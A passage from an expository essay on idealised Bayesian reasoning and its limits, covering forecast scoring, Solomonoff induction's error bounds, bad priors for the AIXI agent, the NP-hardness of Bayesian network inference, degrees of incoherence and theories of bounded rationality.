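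### Scoring a forecast

Yudkowsky's point that no other way of updating has a higher expected score also holds under *log loss*, where forecasters pay the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what turned out to be true, so confident mistakes are expensive. If your posterior for the biased coin is 0.80 and you report a probability of q, your expected loss is

$$-0.80 \ln q - 0.20 \ln (1-q)$$

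This is smallest when q is 0.80, where it is about 0.50. Reporting 0.95 raises it to 0.64.

It doesn't matter how anyone arrives at 0.95. A gambler, a neural network and a machine with unlimited computing power that have seen the same three tosses must each report some number, and under your posterior no number has a better expected result than 0.80. In this sense the ideal applies to bounded reasoners too.

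But suppose your friend started with a credence of only 0.1 that the coin was biased. After the same three heads, her credence is 0.31. Under her posterior, the expected loss is 0.62 for reporting 0.31 and 1.18 for reporting 0.80. Each of you expects to be the better forecaster, and the theorem applies equally to both of you.

A related guarantee doesn't depend on trusting a prior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains it in terms of *regret*, here the extra log loss that one forecaster accumulates relative to another. Suppose you average the forecasts of a pool of forecasters, giving one of them an initial weight of w and updating the weights by Bayes' rule as results come in. Your total loss will never exceed that forecaster's by more than ln(1/w), however many results you see and whatever they are. This is because your probability for the whole series of results is a sum,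 and one of its terms is w times that forecaster's probability for the series, so your probability can't be smaller than that term.

An ordinary laptop that starts with equal weights on ten weather forecasters and updates them by Bayes' rule will never have a total log loss more than ln 10, or about 2.3, above that of the best forecaster. However, this guarantee is relative to the forecasters in the pool, so the loss can still be high if they all predict badly. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails. After twenty tosses, a Bayesian who considers only "fair" and "80% heads" has a total loss of about 14.5, compared with 13.9 for someone who always says 50%. A child who says 50% for seven tosses, spots the pattern and then predicts each toss with 99% confidence has a loss of about 5.

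### When opinions merge

Bayesians often say that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, and this is true of you and your friend. After fifty tosses with forty heads, your odds on the biased coin are about 15,000 to 1 and hers are about 1,700 to 1, so you are both more than 99.9% sure.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. If your friend gives a positive probability to every event that you do, you should be certain that your largest disagreement about any event will shrink towards zero as you both see more of the same evidence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) stresses the importance of this condition. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that if it fails, you must give a positive probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives the two of you towards the greatest possible disagreement.

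The theorem's guarantee also depends on your own prior, since "certain" means that your prior gives the exceptions a probability of zero. The philosopher Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this makes Bayesians arrogant. He considers a hypothesis about an endless series of tosses, such as that it eventually repeats the same pattern for ever, and a reasoner who is open-minded about it. After any finite run, some further tosses would raise her credence in the hypothesis above one half and others would lower it below. Stringing such runs together gives a series that makes her change her mind for ever. In a precise topological sense, almost all series are like this. Yet a convergence theorem similar to Blackwell and Dubins's implies that she must be certain she won't meet one.

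A Bayesian can reply that "almost all" in the topological sense has little to do with probability. In that sense, the share of heads never settles at one half in almost all series of coin flips, yet nobody expects this of a fair coin. The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that open-minded Bayesians will probably fail, but it doesn't answer the charge of arrogance, because the reasoner's confidence in her prior still comes from that prior.

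### Solomonoff's bound and its constant

Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable process, so any two versions of it meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. In 1978 Solomonoff also proved a limit on how much error there can be along the way, which *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes as the main justification for the method on long sequences of low complexity. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, and q the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it. Let K be the *complexity* of the true process, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then

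$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(p_t - q_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

The proof uses the same idea as the regret guarantee. The true process has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so Solomonoff induction's expected log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the process by at most K ln 2. The squared error of a forecast is never more than half its expected extra log loss, which accounts for the 2 in the formula. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* adds that the number of wrong predictions is roughly proportional to K if the process is deterministic.

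For a process with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total squared error of Solomonoff induction over all future predictions is at most 34.7. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is therefore at most about 3,470.

But the length of a program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is a *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any other computer's programs if it has a translator. Changing the machine adds at most the length of a translator to K. This length is a constant because it doesn't grow with the data. If the shortest program for the same process is a million bits longer on another machine, the bound becomes about 346,600. After 100,000 observations, a learner's total squared error can't be more than 100,000 even if every forecast was as wrong as possible, so we learn nothing from the bound about how well it has done.

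Neth gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. Most people expect another zero, and in Python a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter. Learners who use the two machines will eventually agree, but this doesn't settle what to predict after ten zeros. Sterkenburg adds that the constant is harmless only if you choose the two machines before you look at the data. For any given sequence, you can find two machines on which its complexity differs by as much as you like.

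Sterkenburg also doubts that the success of Solomonoff induction supports Occam's advice to favour simple theories. The proof that it learns every computable process requires only that the prior give each such process some positive weight. A prior that favours simple programs does this, but so do many others.

### An agent that never dares to experiment

In a prediction task, the next bit arrives whatever the learner predicted, so bad priors get corrected, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so its bad priors may persist. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. Another agent may do much better in any particular environment.

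*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly a universal prior can turn out. The construction starts with any computable *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every possible history, such as always doing nothing. It then defines an environment that behaves just as an ordinary universal prior would predict for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it goes to what Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is zero forever. A new prior favours this environment over the ordinary prior by 100 to 1. The new prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it counts as universal.

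Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent with this prior is 99% sure that acting leads to hell, so it expects a reward of less than 0.01 from acting. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. It will never discover its mistake, because while it does nothing it sees the same things whether or not hell exists, so the odds stay at 100 to 1.

Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and one can build it around any computable policy. In their example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior is built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow that policy and do worse than random guessing.

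The same change of prior would hardly matter for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with this dogma built in needs a translator of only seven bits to run the original machine's programs, which would add about 2.4 to Solomonoff's bound. A predictor with a slightly worse prior makes a few more mistakes and learns from them, whereas AIXI avoids the actions that would show it was wrong. AIXI still learns what to expect from the policy it follows. An agent that cares only about its next reward also avoids this problem, because threats about the more distant future can't influence it.

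A commenter in the forum thread *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* argued that an agent with a good prior would explore as much as it should without being forced to, and that a forced period of exploration might not save an agent with a bad prior. If so, the problem is the prior. That seems right, but it gives no reason to rely on the optimality theorem, which also holds for the AIXI that does nothing.

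Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy. For example, any rival to the policy of doing nothing must act at some point. Some computable environment leads up to exactly that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing and 0 forever if it acts. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment. A similar environment exists for any other policy and any rival to it. Wald's test, which is the same idea, excluded one of the four rules for the coin, but it excludes no policy when the list includes every computable environment.

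In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same universal machine. But the test can use a different machine, one that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while agents that start with a different action score at least 0.999. With yet another machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

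Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no nontrivial optimality property that is independent of the universal Turing machine used to define its prior. They suggest that researchers should reject as unnatural the machines that make AIXI behave badly, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Agents that explore more than AIXI can meet the weaker standard of doing as well in the long run, on average over time, as any agent could from the position they have reached. To meet it, they must sometimes take actions that they expect to be disastrous. An agent that falls into a trap can also meet the standard, because no agent could do well from inside the trap.

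### Neth's dilemma

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the basic reason comes from an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that predicts bits, a computer can produce a sequence by running the program and always choosing a next bit that the program considers no more likely than the other. The program never does better on this sequence than random guessing. Solomonoff induction learns every sequence that a computer can produce, so it can't be a program.

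Solomonoff induction's predictions are only *limit-computable*, which means that a computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, but can't determine when they have done so. Each prediction is one infinite sum divided by another. The computer can approach both sums steadily from below, but their ratio may go up and down on the way, so a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the computation at some point. If a computer could follow their rule for stopping, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent that explores more than AIXI, is also limit-computable, and meets the weaker long-run standard.

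Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the two main objections to it in ways that conflict. They reply that all the versions converge in the end when told that the predictions depend on the choice of machine, and that a computer can approximate the predictions when told that nobody can compute them. By Putnam's argument, every approximation that a computer can run gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two approximations then fail Blackwell and Dubins's condition, so nothing guarantees that they will ever agree.

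Suppose one laptop treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin, so it assigns probability zero to an endless run of zeros. Another assigns probability one half to the fair coin and one half to endless zeros. After twenty zeros, the second laptop assigns a probability of more than 99.9999% to the next bit being zero, while the first still assigns 50% and always will. Neither is a serious approximation of Solomonoff induction, but serious approximations also miss some patterns.

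One could require all acceptable approximations to ignore the same computable patterns. They would then converge, but the appeal of Solomonoff's prior is that it ignores no computable pattern. Or people might say that their real credences are Solomonoff's and that they only use the program to approximate them. Neth replies that a physical agent probably can't have uncomputable credences.

The theorem about the ideal doesn't cover its approximations, so anyone who claims that two approximations will agree has to show it by studying them. But Neth's argument doesn't show that good approximations will disagree about any data people actually collect.

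Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that a program can be very close to the ideal predictor on average and still forecast badly in a particular environment. Suppose the program's expected total log loss, averaged over environments by the prior, is within 0.01 bits of the ideal's. Its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is then also less than 0.01. The program could still forecast 50% for each of the 10,000 bits that follow a history to which the ideal assigns a probability of one in a million. This adds at most one bit of log loss per forecast, or 0.01 bits in total after weighting by the history's probability. In an environment that always produces this history and then continues in a perfectly regular way, all 10,000 forecasts are off by one half, which gives a total squared error of 2,500. If the ideal assigns that environment a prior of one in a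 million, its own total squared error there is at most about 7.

Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can have excellent average scores and still do badly on rare tasks. The average also depends on the choice of machine. If the program learned under one machine's prior and we judge it by another's, the effect of its approximation error can grow by a factor of roughly 4ᶜ, where c is a number of bits that depends on how hard it is to translate between the machines. When c is ten, that factor is about a million.

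### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the true process often settles on the least bad of them, as with "fair" for the alternating coin, but can also do worse. In 2017 the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen tested Bayesian linear regression on simulated data. The models assumed that the noise was equally large for every data point, but it varied. The data contained no outliers, and the models were otherwise suitable. Yet as the data accumulated, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated models that were further and further from the truth.

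This doesn't contradict the regret guarantee, which applies to the log loss of the whole mixture. By mixing many bad models, the posterior could imitate uneven noise that no single model allowed for, so the log loss stayed low. But the models' average curve was poor. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy was to raise the likelihoods in Bayes' rule to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. They chose the power by checking how well the predictions turned out, a step that isn't part of Bayes' rule.

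An agent can't always add the missing hypothesis. In a game, a player needs to predict opponents who are trying to predict that player. Meulemans and colleagues note that Solomonoff's mixture is one of its own hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI, however, so two AIXIs playing each other would both lack a grain of truth. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked for a reasonably large set of strategies that also contains the best replies for a player who is unsure which strategies in the set the opponents are using.

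Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or forever, but always defect once either player has defected. If you think your opponent is using one of these, your best reply is also in the set. For larger sets, researchers mostly proved that various versions of the problem were impossible to solve.

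*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the set. All the players have access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could try to prove the oracle wrong by asking what the program itself will do and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by choosing between the two answers at random with equal chances, which makes the program equally likely to do either.

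Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players with such priors play a known game repeatedly, they come close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy. When the players don't know the game, the result holds if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and acting as if it were true. So ideal players can give one another a grain of truth. But the strategies are only limit-computable, so a player who has to move within a minute can't wait for the estimates to settle.

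### What is objective

Once people agree on the hypotheses and the prior, there is only one correct posterior for any given data, even for reasoners with too little computing power to calculate it. The regret guarantee requires even less agreement, since it holds for any data and requires only a choice of forecasters to compare against.

Sterkenburg describes it as the establishment view among Bayesians that conclusions are justified only relative to a prior, and that no prior is right for every situation. Even Solomonoff's universal prior depends on a choice of machine, and anyone who wants to use it must also choose an approximation. People can mislead by presenting a conclusion as though the theorems supported it, when the theorems only connect it to choices those people haven't defended. For example, every multiplication in the extinction estimate that Ngo recalled may be correct, but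 the result still depends on the numbers that went into it.

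## How hard the ideal is to compute, and whether getting closer helps

A doctor who wants a credence for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient needs 2³⁰ numbers, or about a billion, and each further fact doubles the total. So even when everyone accepts the hypotheses and the prior, the correct posterior may take too long to calculate. Computer scientists have proved how hard the calculation is in general and found some easy cases. Philosophers have asked whether someone who can't reach the ideal is better off getting closer to it.

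The doctor can save space with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete combination of values. If no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it, each table needs at most eight numbers, so 240 numbers can replace the billion. But to work out how likely a disease is given two symptoms, the doctor may still have to add up the probabilities of about 268 million combinations that include both symptoms.

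### A guest list with thirty names

Suppose you are planning a dinner with 30 possible guests and a long list of rules, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". Checking one guest list against the rules takes a few minutes, but finding a list that satisfies them all could mean trying a billion. Computer scientists call this problem *satisfiability*. It belongs to a class called NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The number of possible guest lists grows much faster, because it doubles with each added name.

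A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick way to solve it would also give a quick way to solve every problem in NP. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that satisfiability is NP-hard, and that complexity theorists believe no NP-hard problem has a quick method that always works.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard too, because a network can represent any satisfiability problem. For the dinner, the network would have a fair coin for each guest and a variable for each rule. A rule's variable is true if the coins satisfy that rule, and a final variable is true if all the rules are satisfied. The probability that the final variable is true is the number of acceptable guest lists divided by 2³⁰. If you could calculate it quickly, you would soon know whether any list works and how many do. Theorists believe that counting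 solutions is much harder than finding one.

Unlike Solomonoff induction, these problems are computable, so a computer would eventually solve them. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a rule can't bind real reasoners if no computer could follow it, and studies which Bayesian rules pass this test. But the test ignores time and memory, so a rule could pass even if following it took longer than the age of the universe.

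### Why an approximate answer may be no easier

Cooper concluded that researchers should look for methods that work in special cases, on average, or approximately. Some approximations are easy. To estimate the probability that a random guest list satisfies every rule, you can draw 10,000 lists and count how many do. Your estimate will almost always be within 0.02 of the right answer, but you can't use it to tell a probability of zero from one in a billion. For that you would need an estimate accurate to within a given percentage of the right answer, and computing one is NP-hard.

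Estimating a probability gets harder when you have evidence to take into account. Suppose machine A picks a guest list at random and lights a lamp if the list satisfies every rule. Machine B ignores the rules and lights the same lamp once in a billion billion tries. Someone tosses a coin to choose a machine, runs it once, and the lamp lights. If no guest list works, the probability that they used machine A is 0. If even one works, A lights the lamp at least about once in a billion tries, which is roughly a billion times as often as B does, so the probability is almost 1. An estimate within 0.49 of the right probability would therefore tell you whether the dinner is possible.

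Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability in a Bayesian network given evidence is NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any calculation. So if P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error for every network. According to Huggins, using randomness and accepting a small chance of failure wouldn't help either, unless another widely held belief among theorists is wrong.

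Cognitive scientists who model thinking as Bayesian inference often answer the charge that their models are intractable by saying that the brain only approximates the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that this isn't enough. They discuss the task of finding the most probable explanation, such as the most likely combination of diseases given a patient's symptoms. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low.

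Yet programs that approximate Bayesian inference often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij explain that these programs do well only on some kinds of input, while the models they are supposed to approximate cover every kind. They don't deny that brains approximate Bayesian inference, but they want modellers to state which inputs a mind has to deal with and to prove that inference is feasible for those inputs.

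### Which problems are easy

Exact inference is quick if the network is almost a tree, meaning that its connections form few loops. The standard measure of this is *treewidth*. An exact algorithm can work through a network in overlapping clusters of variables, and the treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster when the clusters are chosen to keep that size as small as possible. With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 3, each cluster has at most 16 combinations of values, so the algorithm's tables for a network of a thousand variables need only about 16,000 entries. With a treewidth of 29, the table for the largest cluster alone needs about a billion.

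The restriction to networks of low treewidth is hard to avoid. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag show in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that no algorithm can perform inference quickly on every network of high treewidth, assuming that satisfiability takes exponential time. An algorithm might still be fast on a particular family of these networks by exploiting some other feature of them.

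Other restrictions make approximation feasible. You can simulate the network many times and discard the runs that don't match the evidence. Kwisthout points out in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is efficient if the evidence wasn't too improbable to begin with. In the lamp example, the evidence is so improbable that you might discard a billion runs or more for each one you keep.

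Dagum and Luby found a different way to avoid this difficulty in 1997. Sampling can give an estimate that is accurate in percentage terms if there are few observations and no variable's probabilities change by a large factor when the variables pointing to it change. For instance, if a disease raises the probability of a cough from 0.1 to 0.4, the factor is 4. Huggins concludes that determinism is the source of the difficulty, since a network needs probabilities close to 0 or 1 to represent a satisfiability problem. Logical relations are deterministic, because if one claim implies another, the second is certain given the first. Respecting them all, as the ideal requires, can therefore be one of the harder parts of inference.

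### Noticing one link at a time

Nostalgebraist's chains of claims are an easy case for a computer, because the implications run in a single line. Take n claims, each of which implies the next, and start by giving every claim a credence of p, as if they were independent. There are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, but the implications allow only n + 1 of them, because once one claim is true, so are all the later ones. In each allowed combination, the first k claims are false and the rest are true, for some k from 0 to n. The last claim is false only if every claim is. Conditioning on the implications therefore gives

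$$P(\text{last claim}) = 1 - \frac{(1-p)^n}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} (1-p)^k\, p^{\,n-k}} = \frac{1-r^n}{1-r^{n+1}}, \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When p is 0.7, r is 3/7, and the formula reproduces nostalgebraist's figures. In the chain of ten, the probability of the last claim rises to 0.9999 and that of the first falls to 0.57. When p is 0.5, the n + 1 combinations are equally likely, so in a chain of ten the probability of the last claim rises to 0.91 and that of the first falls to 0.09.

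The extreme results come from treating the claims as independent at the start, which implies only about a 5% chance that all nine implications hold. Nostalgebraist thinks it is more accurate to say that you hadn't yet assigned a probability to each combination. If you tried to, you would notice the implications as you went.

As the defender of Bayesianism replied, the choice of links is itself evidence, because the same claim can come at the end of one chain and the start of another. If someone shows you nine claims that lead up to it, your credence in it rises from 0.7 to 0.9999, but if they show you nine of its consequences, your credence falls to 0.57. The defender compared this with a person who tosses a coin ten times and reports only some of the results. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 80% of the time, and the person reports five heads. If you think they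 chose which tosses to report at random, the odds that the coin is biased rise to about 10 to 1. If you know that they report every head and no tails, the other five tosses must have been tails, and the odds are about 9 to 1 that the coin is fair.

Allowing for selection is the right way to treat such a witness, but nostalgebraist was more worried about bad luck. Even if you notice logical facts in no particular order, several in a row may favour the same conclusion and make you far too confident in it. To allow for this, you would need credences about which logical links you were likely to notice, and you would have to guess them with the same rough judgement that produced the original numbers. The defender admitted that the fuller model was too complicated for a quick calculation.

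Nostalgebraist also doubts that such guesses are probabilities. Suppose A feels "very likely", B feels "pretty likely", and A and B together also feel "pretty likely". If "pretty likely" always means 0.7, then B without A has a probability of zero. You never believed that B was impossible without A, but your feelings weren't fine-grained enough to show that B is more likely than A and B together. You can correct the numbers, but you know so many logical facts that you should expect to find more such problems. The defender thought that your real beliefs are your betting odds at each moment, however messy, and that correcting them is just Bayesian updating.

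MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, suggests judging the method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. For any single claim, the best method is a program that prints the right answer, from which we learn nothing about reasoning. MacFie would therefore score methods by their average accuracy over many claims of one kind, and compare only methods that stay within a limit on computing time. Scoring them by their worst case would not help, because always answering one half would win unless some method could solve the problem exactly.

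### Whether less incoherence is better

In Ngo's dialogue, Alice copied some features of the ideal Bayesian and would have reasoned worse as a result. Economists describe this kind of problem with the theory of the *second best*, named after a 1956 paper by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. If you can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may leave you worse off.

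Suppose someone will draw one ticket at random from a drum holding 20 red tickets, 30 blue and 50 green. Your credences are 0.2 for red, 0.3 for blue and, by mistake, 0.8 for green, so they add up to 1.3. You trust your figure for green and restore the total to 1 by lowering red to 0 and blue to 0.2. Your credences are now coherent, but all three are wrong instead of one. Your expected penalty for inaccuracy, measured by squared gaps as before, has risen from 0.71 to 0.76.

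Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed in 2017 that you can become more coherent in a way that improves your accuracy at every step, whatever happens. You choose a measure of accuracy, find the coherent credences closest to yours by the distance that matches that measure, and move straight towards them. For the squared penalty, the matching distance is squared distance, and the closest coherent credences in the example are 0.1 lower for each colour.

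| Credences in red, blue and green | Sure loss | Penalty if red | Penalty if blue | Penalty if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.80 (where you start) | 30p | 1.37 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.15, 0.25, 0.75 (halfway to the closest) | 15p | 1.35 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 (the closest) | 0 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 0, 0.20, 0.80 (your own repair) | 0 | 1.68 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The sure loss comes from a Dutch book with a £1 ticket on each colour. If the bookmaker can stake no more than £1 on each colour, the largest loss they can guarantee equals the smallest total change that would make your credences coherent, which is 0.3 here. Each repair in the table makes this smallest possible total change. Moving towards either one steadily reduces the sure loss, but only moving towards the third row is certain to make you more accurate.

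De Bona and Staffel proved in 2018 that a single way of approaching coherence can bring both benefits. Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) develops this result into a theory of degrees of rationality, in which less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better guides to action. One chapter covers the second-best problem, which arises when people fall short of several norms at once.

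In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Jason Konek accepts that accuracy is a good measure but objects to using sure losses to measure how well credences guide action. Credences are useful because they lead to actions with good results, and avoiding a sure loss is only part of that. For instance, after your own repair, no bookmaker can guarantee you a loss, but you would pay 80p for a ticket on green that is worth 50p. Konek would measure practical value with proper scoring rules as well.

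De Bona and Staffel's guarantee covers a particular move from a particular starting point. It doesn't imply that a less incoherent person is always more accurate, as your own repair shows. The right move may also be hard to find. With three colours, you only have to subtract 0.1 from each credence. But suppose you are certain, for each rule for the dinner party, that the guests who come will satisfy it. Your credences are coherent only if some guest list satisfies all the rules, so even checking whether they are coherent can be NP-hard.

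### Leaving possibilities out

All this assumes that people have credences to correct. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people mostly believe things or don't, because tracking probabilities would be too complicated. Greco (2025) thinks in *Humility and Complexity* that if Harman is right, telling people how far they are from ideal credences would be of little use. In the same way, a perfect account of how birds flap their wings might not help anyone design an aeroplane with rigid wings.

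Greco defends probabilities but gives up one part of the ideal, *regularity*, which requires reasonable people to start by giving every coherent hypothesis some positive probability. Philosophers such as David Lewis have endorsed this requirement, which sounds like a formal version of open-mindedness, because conditionalising can never raise a credence of zero. Greco argues that there are so many coherent hypotheses, including the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat, that only a logically omniscient agent could give them all a probability and keep the probabilities up to date. A person who tried to would show a lack of humility about their own limits.

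An agent that has plain beliefs instead of credences can still have too much to compute. Greco retells Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot works out the consequences of its plan one by one. The bomb goes off just after it proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The robot uses no probabilities, but it still has to decide which consequences to think about.

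Greco therefore divides decisions into two stages. A person first chooses a simplified version of the problem that leaves out nearly everything, which the statistician Leonard Savage called a *small world*, and then uses probabilities within it. A poker player considers which of the 52 cards an opponent might hold and ignores the possibility of a "countess of clovers". This gives the countess a probability of zero, which violates regularity.

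The player could reserve 1% probability for "anything else", but it is hard to say how much anyone should expect to win or lose in that case. Even the ordinary cases leave things out. For example, the player assumes that calling a bet with the better hand wins money, which ignores the possibility that the opponent might get angry and shoot. Greco thinks being open-minded means being ready to replace the small world when something unexpected happens, and conditionalising can't do this. Greco admits that nobody has a good account of how people choose a small world or when they should change it.

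Greco also says that inference within the small world needn't be intractable if the person accepts approximate answers. As a general claim, this conflicts with Dagum and Luby's theorem and with the warning from Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij. But Greco's argument doesn't depend on it, because a small world with ten yes-or-no variables has only 1,024 combinations, and a computer can calculate exact answers at once. Most of the reduction in computation comes from leaving things out, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify what to leave out.

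### A Bayesian and a non-Bayesian in a cave

Getting closer to the ideal should improve an agent's results, and researchers can test this in a simulation. Dantas (2023), in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, sent two programs into randomly generated caves to look for gold. Some rooms contained deadly pits, and one contained a monster called the Wumpus. A breeze suggested a pit in a neighboring room and a stench suggested the Wumpus, but some of these signs were false alarms. A program scored 1,000 for escaping with the gold and −1,000 for dying.

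The Bayesian program was given the true frequencies of pits and false alarms and updated its credences with a Bayesian network. The other program used rules of thumb, such as assuming there are pits next to a breeze until evidence shows otherwise. It either believed a claim, disbelieved it or had no opinion. Dantas ran up to 50,000 trials for each type of cave.

Dantas also scored the programs' beliefs about where the pits and the Wumpus were. Let t be the total amount of truth in a program's beliefs, f the total amount of falsehood and n the number of claims at issue. Dantas used two scores:

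$$\alpha = \frac{t-f}{t+f+0.01}, \qquad \beta = \frac{t-f}{n}$$

When more than about 35% of the rooms had pits, the non-Bayesian program did much better on α. The Bayesian program always did better on β. Caves with that many pits were too dangerous to explore, so both programs had little information about most rooms. The Bayesian program still assigned a credence to each, whereas the other mostly made no judgment.

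Suppose a program has collected 10 units of truth (t) and 1 of falsehood (f), and the Wumpus is in one of three rooms that the program can't safely visit. A credence of 1/3 for each room adds about 1.67 to t and 1.33 to f. This lowers α from 0.82 to 0.67 but raises β slightly. A program with no opinion about the rooms keeps its α of 0.82.

Dantas prefers α partly because the Bayesian's extra credences had no practical benefit in these caves, and partly because a reasoner with limited memory shouldn't gain as much from each additional belief. Both are reasons against having an opinion about everything, and Dantas also attributes the Bayesian's inefficiency to this. They are weaker reasons against updating by Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian program designed to score well on α could do the same calculations and report nothing about the rooms it hadn't explored. The result doesn't contradict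 the accuracy theorems, because they compare sets of credences about the same claims.

The running times and practical scores don't depend on the choice between α and β. The Bayesian's running time grew exponentially with the size of the cave, while the other program's grew only as a power of the size. In caves with few pits and false alarms, the extra computing barely improved the practical score, which was about 360 for both programs in the largest caves. When the chance of a false alarm in each room was 30%, the Bayesian scored 94 and the other program 78, because only the Bayesian took into account how unreliable the breezes and stenches were.

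## Theories of rationality that count the cost of thinking

In Dantas's caves with few pits and false alarms, the Bayesian program did far more computing than the other program and scored about the same. If we judge only the accuracy of beliefs or the quality of decisions, the extra computing doesn't count as waste. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have proposed standards that penalize it. They disagree about whether the thing to optimize is a single decision, a way of thinking or a whole program. Most of their theories still require somebody to do a calculation that is too demanding for a bounded agent.

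### Stopping before the best answer

The economist Herbert Simon argued that real people and firms search only until they find an option that reaches a preset *aspiration level*. He called this *satisficing*. For example, someone selling a house might take the first offer above £300,000. This needs very little computing, but someone has to choose the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that researchers could calculate the best level for some problems but had no general theory of how bounded agents should be designed.

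In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed *type II rationality*, which keeps the Bayesian aim of maximising expected utility but subtracts the value of the time and effort spent deliberating. Thinking for another minute then counts as an action, worth taking only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the minute.

Eric Horvitz applied this idea to medical software in the 1980s. His *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* separates the value of better information about the patient from the drawbacks of getting it, such as delay. Suppose a full Bayesian analysis picks the right treatment 95% of the time but takes 20 minutes, while a rule of thumb gives an immediate answer that is right 85% of the time. If each minute of delay does as much harm as a one-point drop in accuracy, the full analysis scores 75 (95 minus 20) and the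 rule of thumb scores 85. Horvitz also points out that the axioms of probability and utility don't cover how to set up a problem or which method of inference to use when time is short.

### The best program for a given machine

Good's standard is hard to meet. A chess player would have to carry out whichever line of analysis leads to the best move within the time available, and finding that line could take longer than the game. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask for the best program instead of the best decision or the best deliberation.

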